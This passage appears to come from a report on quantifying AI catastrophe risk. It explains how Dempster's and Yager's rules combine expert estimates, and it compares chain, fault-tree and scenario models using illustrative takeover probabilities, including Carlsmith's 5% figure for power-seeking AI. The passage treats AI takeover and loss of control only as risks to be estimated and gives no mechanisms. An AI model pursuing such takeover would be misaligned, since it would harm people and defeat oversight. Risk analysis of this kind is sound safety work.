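In the last two rows, the analyst multiplies the experts' figures. The experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so the belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves the belief at 3% but raises the plausibility to 32%.

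Dempster's rule gives a lower figure than either expert's because it treats their estimates as independent evidence against catastrophe. That independence is doubtful for AI experts, who have often read the same arguments. For experts who share evidence, Lohn describes logarithmic pooling, which gives a result between their separate estimates.

The rules can also produce paradoxes. Suppose one expert gives 99% to an AI takeover and 1% to a catastrophe from misuse, while another gives 99% to no catastrophe and 1% to misuse. Dempster's rule makes misuse certain, because it is the only outcome both experts allow. Yager's rule avoids this but leaves the outcome almost entirely unknown.

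Lohn accepts that these problems are an important shortcoming but still thinks the two extra questions are worth asking. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who formalised Bayesian networks, has often criticised the theory but agrees that it offers "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". An analyst can avoid the disputed rules by reporting each expert's three numbers separately, though whoever makes the decision must still weigh them somehow.

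### Three methods on one example

The table compares a chain, a fault tree and separate scenarios on the three-route example. All the probabilities are illustrative except the chain's 5%, which is Carlsmith's.

| | Chain | Fault tree | Separate scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 5% for takeover by power-seeking AI | 9.7% for the three routes, or 14.2% with a 5% branch for unlisted ones | 3.5% for three concrete scenarios, with a plausibility of 40% |
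| What is missing | Misuse, gradual loss of control and any other route outside the premises | Any evidence for the size of the unlisted branch | Other versions of each route, and all unlisted routes |
| Data needed | Six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps | Probabilities for every basic event and for the unlisted branch, and how the routes are related | Detailed evidence on each scenario, and evidence against catastrophe in general |
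| Suitable decisions | Which disputed step to investigate | Which route or safeguard deserves the most effort | How to defend against a particular threat, and whether known dangers already exceed a limit |

Keeping several models lets people compare results. It also helps because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, different decisions need different models. Rough estimates are often enough for choosing between safeguards if the model represents the causes correctly, but checking whether risk is below a limit requires cautious assumptions and an upper estimate.

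Suppose a regulator wants assurance that the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. The chain's 5%, the scenarios' 3.5% and the fault tree's 9.7% are all below that limit, but adding the branch for unlisted routes takes the tree's total over it. A plausibility of 40% also means that the evidence behind the scenarios is far too weak to provide the assurance. The regulator could still use the scenarios to decide which safeguards to require first.

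Keeping several models up to date takes people and money, and workshop participants worried that the field has too little of either to keep pace with AI. Jackson and colleagues suggest that research groups could share components, such as standard lists of attack steps. That would save work and make the models easier to compare, but a step left out of a shared list would be left out of every model that used it.
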